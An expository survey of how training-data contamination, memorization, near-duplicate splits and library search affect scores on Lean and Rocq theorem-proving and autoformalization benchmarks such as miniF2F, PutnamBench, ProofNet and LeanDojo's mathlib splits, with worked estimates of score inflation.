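# Contamination and Memorization in Formal Proof and Translation Benchmarks

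## What proof and translation benchmarks measure, and how training data can distort the score

Proof assistants are programs that check mathematical proofs step by step. The best known are Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Isabelle. Each requires both the theorem and the proof to be written in its own language. Language models can now do much of this writing, and researchers compare them using benchmarks, which are fixed collections of test problems. Most of the problems come from competitions and textbooks. The problems and many of their solutions are public, and companies train language models on enormous quantities of public text, so a model's training data may already include the answer to a test problem.

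*Contamination* is the presence of test problems or their solutions in a model's training data. How much it matters depends on what the model has to produce and how researchers score the result.

### A theorem and its checker

The statement in the example below comes from *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026). The proof is one of several that work.

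```lean
theorem symmetry_example (a b : Nat) (h : a = b) : b = a := by
  symm
  exact h
```

The first line is the *formal statement*. It names the theorem, introduces two natural numbers a and b, assumes that a = b (labeled h), and ends with the claim b = a. The word `by` opens the proof. The other two lines are *tactics*, commands that transform the current goal. `symm` changes the goal from b = a to a = b, and `exact h` proves it using the assumption h. Lean uses the tactics to build a *proof term*, a fully explicit version of the argument, and a small program called the kernel checks that term against the statement. According to the Lean reference manual, the kernel does nothing else, so an error in a tactic cannot make a false theorem pass.

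Longer proofs cite results that other people have already proved. For Lean, most of these are in mathlib, its main public library of mathematics. *miniCTX* (Hu, Zhu and Welleck, 2024) gives a small example. It defines a function s by s(x) = x · x and proves that s(x) = x² with the single tactic `rw [s, pow_two]`. The tactic unfolds the definition of s and then applies `pow_two`, a mathlib lemma that equates x² with x · x. Anyone who writes this proof has to know the lemma's name.

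### Two tasks and how researchers score them

In the proving task, the model receives a formal statement and must write a proof that the proof assistant accepts. The usual tests are miniF2F and PutnamBench, two sets of competition problems. Scoring needs no human judgement because the proof assistant checks each attempt. A model's output varies between attempts, so researchers let it try repeatedly and report pass@N, the share of problems for which at least one of N attempts is accepted. Yousefzadeh and Cao (2025), in *Advocate for Complete Benchmarks for Formal Reasoning*, treat 32 attempts as the field's minimum standard. *CAM-Bench* (2026), a set of applied mathematics problems in Lean, reports pass@32, while Hu and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o eight attempts.

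The score depends a good deal on N, the number of attempts allowed per problem. If a model has a 5% chance of proving a problem on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95^N, or 34% for eight attempts and 81% for 32. A larger N also helps a model that has partly memorized a published proof, because reproducing it correctly once in 32 attempts earns full credit.

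In formal translation, which the literature calls autoformalization, the model receives a theorem in ordinary mathematical prose and must write the formal statement. ProofNet, a set of textbook exercises, is a common test. Lean can confirm that the statement *compiles*, meaning that it is well-formed, but a well-formed statement can still differ in meaning from the original theorem. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes how this happens even in published benchmarks. A translator who turns "for all positive integers n" into a claim about Lean's natural numbers has included zero. Subtraction on those numbers also stops at zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0.

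Translations must therefore also be checked for meaning. *MathAtlas* (2026), a benchmark of graduate-level mathematics, counts a translation as correct only if it compiles and has the same meaning as its source. Where a trusted formal version exists, researchers can try to prove in Lean that it and the model's version imply each other. *SHADOWBENCH* (2026) uses this test, called BEq+. Where there is no trusted version, researchers rely on human experts or other language models to judge whether the meanings match.

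In *Beyond Compilation* (2026), Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues measured how often translations compile but fail a check for faithfulness. They gave eight systems 227 university-level statements to translate, and accepted a translation only if it compiled and two language models both graded its faithfulness at least 9 out of 10. Every system's compile rate was higher than its pass rate, by 1.3 to 29.5 percentage points. For the system with the largest gap, 87.2% of translations compiled and 57.7% passed. Human reviewers read the 67 translations from that system that compiled but failed, and a majority of reviewers confirmed 54 as real errors.

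The judges also make mistakes. Herald, a translation model, had a reported accuracy of 97% on miniF2F according to a language-model judge. Yousefzadeh and Cao reproduced that figure, but when they checked the translations by hand, the accuracy was 67%. With stronger translators, a judge can instead reject correct translations. When Zhang and colleagues graded GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, a closer review found that the translators were at fault in only 4 of the 54 rejections. Translation scores therefore contain measurement error that proving scores do not, separate from any effect of training data contamination.

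Neither scoring method detects where an answer came from. The kernel checks only whether a proof term proves the statement, so it correctly accepts a valid proof whether the model worked it out or reproduced it from a web page in its training data. An accepted proof establishes the theorem, but concluding that the model can prove similar theorems requires separate evidence.

### What a model may have read

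Yousefzadeh and Cao divide a complete benchmark problem into four parts: an informal statement, an informal proof, a formal statement and a formal proof. Each can appear in the training data without the others. The library the proof uses is a fifth layer. An exercise from Walter Rudin's analysis textbook, which is also in ProofNet, illustrates all five. It asks the reader to show that any closed subset of a separable metric space can be split into two parts, one perfect and the other finite or countable.

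| Layer | Example | What it gives a model in the proving task | What it gives a model in the translation task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informal statement | The exercise as Rudin printed it | Background | The question |
| Informal proof | A worked solution on a course page | The idea of the proof | Little |
| Formal statement | The Lean version in a public benchmark repository | The question | The answer |
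| Formal proof | A Lean proof in somebody's public code | The answer | The answer, since the file also contains the statement |
| Library | mathlib's definition `Perfect` and the lemmas about it | Steps to cite | Vocabulary |

The reason to keep the tasks apart is that a public file of formal statements without proofs (third row) does modest damage to a proving benchmark but contains the answers to a translation benchmark.

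Informal proofs are the hardest of these layers to trace. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists blog posts, teaching materials and solution write-ups among the ways test problems enter training data. Such texts keep a problem's structure but change its wording, so exact-wording searches miss them. Some developers now check each layer separately, as in *Pythagoras-Prover* (2026), which compares training examples with test problems by prose, Lean statement and proof skeleton.

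The library is a special case because a prover is supposed to know it, as a mathematician is supposed to know the standard theorems. Problems arise when the test theorems come from the library or when a model has memorized one version of it. *LAMP* (2026) notes that provers trained on a fixed snapshot of mathlib can fail after its maintainers rename or retire a lemma. Hu and colleagues therefore distinguish three degrees of novelty in a test theorem. In the weakest, the training data lacks only the proof. In the next, it also lacks the surrounding definitions and lemmas, and in the strongest, it lacks the whole project.

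### From exposure to recall, and from recall to the score

*Memorization* means producing an answer by recalling training text instead of working it out. *Inflation* is the gap between a measured score and the score the model would get on comparable problems it has not seen. Contamination does not always lead to memorization, and memorization does not always inflate the score.

DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, a Lean prover from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is a rough example of a model failing to recall benchmark material it was trained on. Its developers say they trained it on the validation half of miniF2F. Yousefzadeh and Cao found that it proved 64% of the problems in that half, with 32 attempts at each. The developers did not disclose how many of the proofs were in the training data, so outsiders cannot tell whether the model failed to learn proofs of the other 36% or was never trained on them.

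In a controlled experiment reported in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained dozens of small language models from scratch on text that included between 0 and 3,162 copies of the test problems and solutions from MATH, a set of competition problems in ordinary prose. With up to about 10 copies, the models scored close to models that had seen none. Around 100 copies, the scores jumped. The gains disappeared when the experimenters reworded the problems or changed only the numbers, so the models had learned the texts and no mathematics. The threshold of 100 should not be carried over to commercial systems, because the largest model had 344 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and larger models gained more from the same number of copies.

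The length of the answer also mattered. Schaeffer and colleagues let the models choose their words with some randomness, without which repeated attempts would be identical. With 316 copies in training, this randomness cut the largest model's accuracy by about 45% on solutions of up to 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) and by nearly 100% on solutions of 400. Formal proofs vary in length far more than that, from the two lines of the proof above to more than 1,200 in a hand-written Lean proof of one Olympiad problem in miniF2F. Recall of a whole proof could plausibly explain a success when the proof is short, but is a much weaker explanation when it is long, although a model could still remember the main idea and rebuild the rest.

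A model can also memorize test labels without scoring much higher on the test. Magar and Schwartz (2022), in *Data Contamination*, trained BERT, an early language model, on Wikipedia together with half of a labelled test set. They defined memorization as how much better the model filled in the labels of seen items than unseen ones, and exploitation as how much better it performed the actual task on seen items after further training. In one setting, with 100 copies of a test that grades the sentiment of sentences, memorization was 15% and exploitation was less than 1%. With 200 copies in a smaller body of text, memorization was 60% and exploitation was almost 40%.

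Where recall does help, the size of the effect varies. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) uses 2,048 small programming tasks, each with four possible answers. A private, arbitrary fact determines the right answer, so no model could find it by reasoning. Singh trained two versions of each model, each on the facts for a different half of the tasks, and compared the two versions on the same task. Exposure raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 points from a chance level of about 25%, although each fact had appeared 32 times in each of two formats. Unlike in the MATH experiment, most of the advantage remained when Singh reworded the tasks. The rewording did not change the arbitrary fact, so a model that had memorized it could still use it.

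### The arithmetic of inflation

Let c be the share of test problems that a model saw in training. Then

measured score = c × (score on seen problems) + (1 − c) × (score on unseen problems).

If the seen and unseen problems are equally difficult, the inflation is the measured score minus the score on unseen problems. This equals c × (score on seen − score on unseen), where c is the fraction of the benchmark the model has seen. For example, if a model has seen 30% of a benchmark and proves 90% of those problems and 50% of the rest, its measured score is 0.3 × 90 + 0.7 × 50 = 62%, and the inflation is 12 points. If the model had recalled nothing useful, it would have scored 50% on both groups, and the same contamination would not have inflated its score.

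The seen and unseen problems may not be equally difficult, because famous problems attract the most published solutions and may also be easier than obscure ones. Suppose the invented model would have proved 70% of the seen problems without having read them. Exposure then added only 20 points on 30% of the test, which inflates the overall score by 6 points.

The formula also applies to a correction that some researchers now make, which is to mark leaked items wrong and recompute the score. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports a test of four public base models (models not yet tuned to follow instructions) on 20 general benchmarks, none of them in Lean. After answering one test question, some of the models wrote out other questions from the same test with their answers. Marking those items wrong lowered the average score by 1.3 points for the least affected model and by 16.6 for the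 most affected, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base. This correction can make a score too low because it assumes that the model would have failed all the marked items unaided. It would give the invented prover 35%, although the prover scores 50% on comparable unseen problems. The correction also misses leaked items that the model does not recite in full, and these can make the score too high.

Contamination does not necessarily change which model ranks first. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026) compared 47 public models, now several generations old, on original and paraphrased questions and found a correlation of 0.997 between the two rankings. If all the models were trained on the same web pages, their scores rise together. The ranking changes when one model was trained on many more such pages than the others. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base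 went from first to last of the four after the correction.

For commercial models, outsiders usually know the overall score but none of the quantities on the right side of the equation. A measured score of 62% fits the invented case above, but it also fits a model that has seen 60% of the problems and proves 70% of those and 50% of the others, or one that has seen none and would prove 62% of any comparable set. The share c is unknown because companies keep their training data private. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 developers and found that none adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its evaluations. Yousefzadeh and Cao likewise criticise the developers of specialised provers, who, with a few exceptions, do not fully disclose their training sets. Developers can search their own data, and *daVinci-Prover*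 (2026) reports that such a search found 29 of 2,137 test problems in the training data of its Lean prover. A search for exact matches gives only a minimum for c, because it misses paraphrases.

Even if c is known, outsiders can rarely make the comparison needed to find the scores on seen and unseen problems. Singh's ideal comparison uses two versions of one model that differ only in their training data, but no company publishes such a pair. Xiao and Cheng instead used existing results to compare models trained before a benchmark's release with models trained after it. In one collection of 12 models, 9 of the 11 benchmarks had no model old enough to serve as the clean group. In a larger collection of 69, the clean models were few, old and weak, and on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the estimated effect of exposure was positive or negative depending on the method of averaging.

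## Mathlib test theorems in the training data of language models

*Proof Artifact Co-Training for Theorem Proving with Language Models* (Han, Rute and colleagues, 2021) reports the earliest detailed search of training data for Lean test theorems. The researchers trained a prover on one part of mathlib and tested it on another. Answers could leak through web text in the model's earlier training data or through the part of mathlib used for training.

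### The 2021 audit

Han and colleagues pre-trained their largest model, which had 837 million parameters, on the web text that OpenAI had used for GPT-3, and then on WebMath, a collection of arXiv papers, Math StackExchange posts and Python code from GitHub. They then trained it on Lean proofs. They assigned each mathlib theorem to the training, validation or test set by converting its name into a number between 0 and 1. The best model proved 48.4% of the 3,071 test theorems.

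This procedure kept the proofs of test theorems out of the Lean training set but not out of the web text, because a web crawl can include copies of mathlib's files. Han and colleagues therefore searched the two web crawls and the three parts of WebMath for the names of the test theorems, without the prefix that marks a theorem's place in the library. For `nat.div_eq_sub_div`, they searched for `div_eq_sub_div`. They found 595 of the names. Many of the matches were harmless, but some were in Lean files, and in some cases the text included a proof of the test theorem.

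Another 160 test theorems had names without an underscore. Such names can be ordinary words that would match a lot of unrelated text, so Han and colleagues did not search for them and assumed that the data contained these theorems. With the 595, this makes 755 theorems, about a quarter of the test set. Excluding these theorems lowered the models' pass rates by 0.6 to 1.1 percentage points, and the best model's rate went from 48.4% to 47.4%.

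The two rates imply that the best model proved about 51% or 52% of the 755 flagged theorems, roughly 4 points above its rate on the others. Because the flagged theorems are a quarter of the test, this gap inflates the overall rate by 1 point. The gap is a poor measure of recall, because the flagged group mixes a few theorems whose proofs were in the data with many whose names alone appeared there. It is still small compared with the paper's main result, an increase from 32.2% to 48.4% from a new training method.

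Searching by name works well for copied library files, since a theorem usually keeps its name when someone copies the file. It also raises false alarms, for example when a forum post mentions a lemma or when two lemmas have the same short name under different prefixes. It misses proofs published under another name, proofs in ordinary prose, and versions of the same theorem in other proof assistants. Han and colleagues looked for phrases typical of two other systems, Metamath and HOL. They found none from Metamath but a fair number of HOL documents. They did not count these as contamination, although they thought the documents might help the model.

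### Theorems newer than the training text

Dates can be used to check for contamination without relying on names. Some of the test theorems entered Lean or mathlib only after Han and colleagues collected the web text, so that text could not contain Lean proofs of those theorems. After writing most of the paper, they also collected the theorems added to mathlib in the five weeks since they extracted their Lean data, and called this set future-mathlib.

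| Theorems tested | Number | Proved by the best model |
|---|---|---|
| Whole test set | 3,071 | 48.4% |
| Test set without the 755 flagged theorems | 2,316 | 47.4% |
| Test theorems added after April 18, 2020 (after both web crawls) | 1,350 | 45.6% |
| Test theorems added after September 11, 2020 (after WebMath) | 544 | 43.3% |
| future-mathlib | 2,807 | 37.1% |

The model scored 2.8 and 5.1 points lower on the two newer groups of test theorems than on the whole set. Recall of web text may explain part of this gap, but newer theorems may also be harder, and with only 544 theorems, chance alone can easily move a score by 2 points. These theorems also came from the same snapshot of mathlib as the training set, so the model had trained on many of their neighbors.

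future-mathlib removes that advantage, and the score drops further. The drop is larger than the table suggests because the new theorems included many trivial ones. The one-word tactic `refl`, which proves statements that are true by definition, proved 11.6% of them, against 1.1% of the original test set. The model proved 94% of these trivial theorems. Leaving them out, it proved about 30% of the rest, whereas its score on the original test set would stay close to 48%.

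Han and colleagues attributed the lower score to new definitions and concepts that were absent from the model's training data. They also noted a weakness of random splits, in which a test theorem can appear as a lemma in the proof of a training theorem. Both explanations predict a lower score on future-mathlib, and the experiment cannot distinguish between them.

The audit would be much harder to repeat today. WebMath took only Python code from GitHub, which kept out most copies of mathlib unless the filter failed. Hu and colleagues note that virtually all modern language models train on public GitHub code, so their training data probably includes the proofs in any test set taken from mathlib. Some developers now assume this overlap. *AIProver* (2026), which describes a system for formal translation, puts all 18,757 of its items from mathlib and CSLib, Lean's computer science library, into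 the training set. It tests the system on 71 textbook theorems and on 700 theorems from the library of Mizar, an older proof assistant. According to the paper, those Mizar theorems have no Lean version anywhere online. The developers also wrote their own prose versions of them instead of using the published abstracts. This rules out recall of a Lean translation, but the test is also harder, since the median test theorem has 283 words, against 64 for a training item from mathlib. A lower score on it would therefore not by itself show how much recall had helped on mathlib.

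### Near-duplicates across a random split

Even a model trained only on the Lean training set could have an unfair advantage on the test set, because mathlib contains many groups of nearly identical theorems. *LeanDojo* (Yang, Swope and colleagues, 2023) gives an example about quaternions. The mathlib lemma `conj_mul` states that the conjugate of a product is the product of the conjugates in reverse order. Two lemmas further down the file cover the cases where one of the factors is already a conjugate. Both have the same proof, `rw [conj_mul, conj_conj]`, so if a random split puts one in the training set and the other in the test set, the model can prove the test lemma by repeating a line it has memorized.

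Yang and colleagues built a benchmark of 98,734 mathlib theorems and split it in two ways, each with 2,000 test theorems. One split was random. In the other, called novel premises, every test proof had to use at least one premise (an existing lemma or definition) that no training proof used. Two quaternion lemmas in the benchmark rely on the same premises, so under this rule they can't be divided between training and test.

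LeanDojo then trained its prover, ReProver, separately on each split. ReProver searches the library for useful premises before it writes each tactic. LeanDojo compared it with a version that does not search the library, with GPT-4, and with `tidy`, a mathlib tactic that tries a fixed set of heuristics. Each prover had one attempt of up to ten minutes per theorem.

| Prover | Random split | Novel premises split | Share of the random-split score kept |
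|---|---|---|---|
| `tidy` | 23.8% | 5.3% | 22% |
| GPT-4 | 29.0% | 7.4% | 26% |
| ReProver without search | 47.6% | 23.2% | 49% |
| ReProver | 51.2% | 26.3% | 51% |

ReProver's score fell by about half. On a later benchmark for Lean 4, the current version of Lean, it fell from 48.6% to 19.9%. Yang and colleagues concluded that random splits had led earlier papers to overestimate how well their provers performed.

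The table does not show how much of the fall comes from memorization. `tidy` cannot memorize anything because it uses no machine learning, yet it lost a larger share of its score than ReProver did. GPT-4 had the same training data for both splits, and it also lost about three quarters of its score. The novel premises theorems must therefore be harder, probably because the rule excludes the many small theorems that a prover can finish without citing any lemma. A direct measurement would use the same test theorems to compare two models, one trained with the near-duplicates and one without, but Yang and colleagues changed the test theorems along with the training set.

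The novel premises rule also doesn't control for what was in a model's pretraining data. Many of the proofs were on GitHub before GPT-4's training cutoff in September 2021, and Yang and colleagues' prompt gave GPT-4 each theorem's full name and file path. GPT-4 still proved only 5 percentage points more of the random test set than `tidy`. Either it had memorized few of the proofs, or the prompt's request for 35 candidate tactics at a time kept it from reproducing them. *Learning to Repair Lean Proofs from Compiler Feedback* (2026) removes the name as a cue by calling every theorem `lean_problem`. It also keeps all altered copies of a proof on the same side of the split.

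Other recent work on Lean splits the library by file. *DAPS* (2026), a paper on premise selection, reports results on a random sample of mathlib and on a sample from source files excluded from training. Excluding whole files prevents neighboring lemmas, such as the quaternion pair, from being split between training and test, but a near-duplicate can also be in another file. Random splits are still used. *Premise Selection for a Lean Hammer* (2025) tests on 500 randomly chosen mathlib theorems and, separately, on theorems from outside mathlib.

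In *ProofEvolve*, Ye, Guan and colleagues (2026) measured duplication among 20,554 theorems from Lean Workbook, a public set of competition-style problems. Each theorem had a machine-written proof. They compared the statements automatically and removed 46.6% of the theorems as exact or near duplicates. The largest group of matching theorems had 106 members. They set aside 1,000 of the remaining theorems for testing and used the others to build a library of proofs that their prover could consult.

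Ye and colleagues then asked five Claude models to compare each test theorem with its 64 closest entries in the library. Each model had to flag the theorem if an entry stated the same problem with different variable names or constants, or if an entry's proof would work when copied. Ye and colleagues dropped the 256 of 1,000 theorems that at least two models flagged. So about a quarter of the test set still had a close match after fairly thorough automatic cleaning. The true share could be higher or lower, because models from one family may make the same mistakes.

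On the 744 theorems that remained, the prover's success rate rose from 49.5% without the library to 53.4% with the library's eight most relevant proofs. Eight randomly chosen proofs gave almost no gain. Over three runs, the prover succeeded 351 times with the relevant proofs on theorems it had failed without them. In 29 of these successes, the accepted proof was a word-for-word copy of one it had been given. Copying therefore explains a small part of the gain, although the count leaves out copies with slight changes. The screening also covers only the library. The underlying model may have been trained on Lean Workbook, in which case recall also contributes to the 49.5%.

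### When knowing the library is legitimate

A prover is supposed to know mathlib, so a remembered lemma is not always contamination. Han and colleagues make this point about users of their tool, who benefit from anything it has learned from public sources. A useful test is what someone could have known when the theorem was new. A mathematician adding a theorem to mathlib may use every lemma already there and may copy the proof of a similar lemma a few lines above. They cannot use the proof of the new theorem itself, or later results that depend on it.

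The quaternion lemmas show the difference. If the test theorem is the later of the pair and the model has trained on the earlier one, repeating the earlier proof is what a competent person would do. If the test theorem is the earlier one, the model has learned its proof from a lemma that did not yet exist when a person had to prove it. A random split produces both situations equally often. Some tests explicitly provide the legitimate kind of help. For example, miniCTX gives the model the part of the file that comes before the theorem.

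Leakage is milder when a training proof cites the test theorem as a lemma. The model can learn from the citation that the theorem is true and what it is useful for, but not how to prove it. In formal translation, the citation may reveal the theorem's name, but usually not its full statement.

Respecting the order of the library makes a score fair but not informative about harder problems. A prover can legitimately score well by adapting proofs from nearby lemmas, and that score is a reasonable predictor of how it will do on routine additions to the library. It is a much weaker predictor for theorems with no close relative, so Yang and colleagues argue for giving more weight to the difficult split. Familiarity with mathlib may not transfer to other Lean projects either, which *TaoBench* (2026) examines by using a textbook's own definitions.

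### Library search during the test

A prover with a search tool can look up lemmas it has not memorized. By 2025 mathlib contained more than 230,000 theorems, according to *Lean Finder* (2025), and developers now routinely give provers such a tool. In *Awakening the Sleeping Agent* (2026), for example, the model can send a query in ordinary mathematical language and receive theorem names with their formal statements. On 69 research-level theorems from mathlib, the system in *LeanSearch v2* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found 46.1% of the groups of premises behind the proofs within its first ten results.

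When mathlib already contains a test theorem, a prover can solve the problem by citing it. Yang and colleagues ran ReProver on ProofNet, whose problems come from textbooks. One exercise asks for a proof that the nonzero elements of a finite field multiply to −1. ReProver's whole proof was `exact` followed by the name of the mathlib theorem that states this fact. Lean accepts this proof, although a student who cited the same theorem would get no credit. The exercise was one of three in ProofNet that ReProver solved and the version without search did not.

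Ye and colleagues report a similar case from combinatorics. The task was to prove that a permutation and its inverse have the same cycle type, meaning that they split into cycles of the same lengths. The mathlib lemma `Equiv.Perm.cycleType_inv` is exactly this statement, and all five open-weight models in that experiment solved the problem. They could have done so without contaminated training data, since a model could have found the lemma for the first time during the test.

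How much a search tool reveals about a test theorem depends on what the tool returns and which version of mathlib the prover uses. If the theorem comes from mathlib and the search covers the whole library, a query that restates the theorem will return its name. The prover can then finish in one line if the theorem is loaded. If the test loads only what came before the theorem, Lean rejects the name as unknown, and the prover learns little more than that the theorem is true, though it could still copy the argument if the tool also returned proofs. A similar leak can develop in a test that was clean at release if somebody later adds one of its theorems to mathlib and the search tool covers the newer version.

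The usual defence is to limit the search to what was available at the theorem's position in the library. Sun, Shi and colleagues (2026) do this for Rocq in *On Reasoning-Centric LLM-based Automated Theorem Proving*. Their system has a language model write a proof plan in plain language, then finds existing lemmas and proofs that resemble the plan and shows the model eight of each. It searches the theorems in CoqStoq, a benchmark of Rocq projects that also supplies the test theorems, so an unrestricted search could retrieve the answer to the problem the system is working on. Sun and colleagues therefore allow it to retrieve only material that the current file has already imported or proved.

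With this rule in place, the system proved 138 of 200 randomly chosen theorems. Sun and colleagues varied the search method and the way the model reviews its own steps, but not the rule, so the size of the leak it prevents is unknown. The rule also has no effect on what the training data of the underlying model, OpenAI's o4-mini, contained about these public projects.

Lean researchers use the same rule. Han and colleagues ran each test at the theorem's original position in the library, so the prover could not use later theorems. ReProver searched only the premises available to each theorem, on average 33,160 out of 130,262. Yang and colleagues introduced this limit mainly to make the search easier, and the limited search found more of the right premises than a search of the whole library. *CSLibPremiseBench* (2026), a test of premise search in CSLib, likewise limits the candidates by imports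 and by their order in the source files.

Leaks can also come from the prompt. *Can Open-Weight LLMs Produce Kernel-Verified Coq Proofs?* (2026) describes a pilot study in which each model sees the part of the file before the theorem it must prove. When two test theorems come from the same file, the proof of the earlier one can appear in the prompt for the later one. The researchers replace the affected theorem and check again until no such overlap remains.

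Some developers rely partly on instructions to prevent leakage. The Lean prover in *h1* (2026) works with all of mathlib loaded. Its prompt states that the environment contains no ready-made proof of the target and instructs it to work on the proof instead of exploring the environment. This may discourage a model from looking for a leaked answer, but it cannot prevent a one-line proof when mathlib already contains the theorem.

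## Published solutions to miniF2F and PutnamBench

Most of the competition problems in miniF2F and PutnamBench have had solutions on the web for years, and many now have public Lean proofs as well. If these solutions had stayed out of the training data, the problems could separate recall from reasoning more cleanly than library theorems do, because a prover is expected to recall mathlib's lemmas but has no comparable need to recall solutions to old contest problems.

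### The two benchmarks and their best scores

miniF2F, which OpenAI researchers released in 2021, has 488 problems, 244 for validation and 244 for testing. They come from American school contests (the AMC and AIME), the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and ordinary coursework. *FIMO* (2023), a dataset of Olympiad problems, counts only 40 IMO problems among the 488 and describes most of the others as relatively trivial.

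PutnamBench is harder than miniF2F. Its problems come from the Putnam Competition, an exam for undergraduates in the United States and Canada on which the median score is typically zero. *PutnamBench* (2024) introduced 640 theorems, and the Lean set has since grown to 672. About 60% of Putnam problems ask for an answer as well as a proof, according to Trishul Lab's *PutnamBench* project page. The benchmark keeps the answer separate from the theorem, so a system can be given the answer and asked only for the proof, or asked for both. Asking for both is harder, but it also lets a system recall the answer from memory, and a number or formula is much easier to remember than a proof.

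When PutnamBench appeared, all the methods its developers tried, taken together, proved less than 1% of its problems. The table shows how fast scores on both benchmarks have risen since 2023. The first two miniF2F figures come from the survey *From Solvers to Research* (2026), which collects results as developers reported them.

| System | Date | miniF2F test half | PutnamBench problems proved |
|---|---|---|---|
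| ReProver | June 2023 | 26.5% | not reported |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | April 2025 | 88.9% | 47 |
| Seed-Prover | 2025 | 99.6% | 331 |
| Pythagoras-Prover-32B | June 2026 | 93.0% | 93 |
| Goedel-Architect, one run | June 2026 | 99.2% | 508 |
| Goedel-Architect, guided by informal proofs | June 2026 | 100% | 597 |
| Aleph Prover | August 2026 | not reported | 672 |

The number of attempts allowed per problem varies widely. ReProver had one, and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 had up to 8,192 on miniF2F. Pythagoras-Prover writes each proof in one go, while the systems with the highest scores plan a proof, read Lean's error messages and repair what failed. Chung, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Goedel-Architect*, describe a system that first writes a blueprint, a set of formal lemmas leading up to the theorem. It then proves the lemmas in parallel and rewrites the blueprint around those it could not prove.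 They believe it is the first Lean prover to solve all 244 test problems in miniF2F.

PutnamBench was fully solved two months later. Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* (2026) reports 672 of 672 on August 25, up from the 668 that Logical Intelligence had reported in January. According to *Numina Fuse* (2026), perfect scores have since been reported for three other systems with the answers filled in, and for Midas Prover without them.

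### Formal proofs in public repositories

In 2024, Hu and colleagues looked for published Lean proofs of miniF2F's 244 test problems. The benchmark's own repository contained full proofs of 72. These were in Lean 3, the previous version of the language, but they translate directly into Lean 4. Twelve more, all from the IMO, had full proofs in mathlib's archive of Olympiad problems or in Compfiles, a public catalog of competition problems proved in Lean. So at least 84 of the test problems, including 12 of the 19 from the IMO, had full formal proofs on GitHub, a standard source of training data.

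Yousefzadeh, Cao and Ospanov (2024), in *A Lean Dataset for International Math Olympiad*, counted 20 IMO problems in the test half, 6 of which already had public proofs, and wrote Lean proofs for the other 14. Hu and colleagues counted 12 of 19, and neither paper explains the difference. Either way, every IMO problem in the test half now has a public proof. Yousefzadeh and colleagues advised against training on these proofs and hoped that publishing them would push developers to keep training and test data apart.

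A year later, *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh, 2025) released miniF2F-v2, a corrected edition of the benchmark with a formal proof for every problem. The corrections changed more than 300 of the Lean statements, so many of the proofs do not fit the original versions, but they still contain the argument and most of the Lean needed to carry it out. For any model whose training data reaches into 2026, close to 100% of miniF2F problems may have a published formal proof.

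PutnamBench's maintainers tried to prevent this by asking entrants not to share proofs publicly, according to a 2024 copy of the benchmark's instructions. Many Lean proofs of its problems exist anyway, now that several systems have solved the whole set. *Par for the Proof* (2026), for example, shortens existing Lean proofs of PutnamBench problems, cutting one proof of a 1964 problem by 95.6%. If shortened proofs spread, they will be easier to memorize than the originals.

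Recall of published Lean proofs is still a poor explanation for the perfect scores on PutnamBench. Aleph's proofs average 924 lines, and the system averaged 2,538 calls to Lean and about six hours per problem. Goedel-Architect proved 200 problems from its first blueprints and reached 508 only after 16 rounds of revision, with roughly equal gains each time the number of rounds doubled. A system reproducing finished proofs would probably succeed early. This pattern does not rule out that the systems remembered ideas from informal solutions, since turning an idea into hundreds of lines of Lean also takes many rounds.

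### A bound on the effect of the 84 proofs

*Pythagoras-Prover* reports that its 32-billion-parameter model proved 227 of the 244 problems in the test half of miniF2F (93.0%), with 2,048 attempts at each. At most 84 of these were among the problems that Hu and colleagues counted as exposed, so the model solved at least 143 of the other 160, or 89.4%. If those 160 are about as hard as the exposed ones, the 84 published proofs inflated the overall score by less than 4 points, even if the model recalled every one of them.

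The bound is narrow only because the score is so high. In tests by Ospanov and colleagues, the older DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 proved 122 problems (50.0%) in the original test half. It may have solved as few as 38 of the 160 unexposed problems (24%) or as many as 122 (76%). This uncertainty leaves claims about provers from that period much more open to doubt than claims about recent ones.

The bound also depends on the number of exposed problems, which was at least 84 even in 2024. If k problems are exposed, the lowest possible score on the rest is (227 − k) / (244 − k). Adding the seven remaining IMO problems gives k = 91 and a floor of 88.9%, almost the same as for k = 84. The floor is 81.9% with 150 exposed problems, 61.4% with 200, and zero with 227 or more. miniF2F-v2 came out about seven months before Pythagoras-Prover, and outsiders cannot tell whether the models on which Pythagoras-Prover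 was built were trained on the miniF2F-v2 proofs.

Some evidence suggests that a public proof does not guarantee that a model will solve a problem. In its first run, Goedel-Architect missed two miniF2F problems, problem 6 of the 1984 IMO and an algebra problem from the 2007 shortlist (the candidates for that year's exam). Yousefzadeh and colleagues had published a 380-line Lean proof of the 1984 problem, and miniF2F-v2 includes a proof of the shortlist problem. Either these proofs were missing from the training data or the model could not reproduce them.

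Chung and colleagues then gave the system informal proofs of both problems, written by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the system solved both after several attempts. Gemini may have derived those proofs itself, or it may have memorized them, since informal solutions to both problems are easy to find online.

The main limit of the calculation is that it covers only the effect of the published *formal* proofs. Almost every problem in miniF2F has an informal solution online, so a model could have seen the idea of a proof in training for any of the 160 "unexposed" problems. Its remaining task is then closer to translating a proof than discovering one.

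Training sets also draw on the same contests. Pythagoras-Prover took its hardest training problems from a collection of Olympiad, AIME, AMC and forum problems. Only rewritten versions went into the first stage of training, where the model learns from worked examples. The original problems went into the reinforcement-learning stage, where the model attempts problems and is rewarded when Lean accepts its proof. If the collection included a miniF2F problem, the model would have practiced on a test problem. The developers looked for overlaps between training and test problems, but a search can miss reworded ones. Many of the worked examples also came from another prover, Goedel-Prover-V2-32B, which could have passed on proofs it had memorized.

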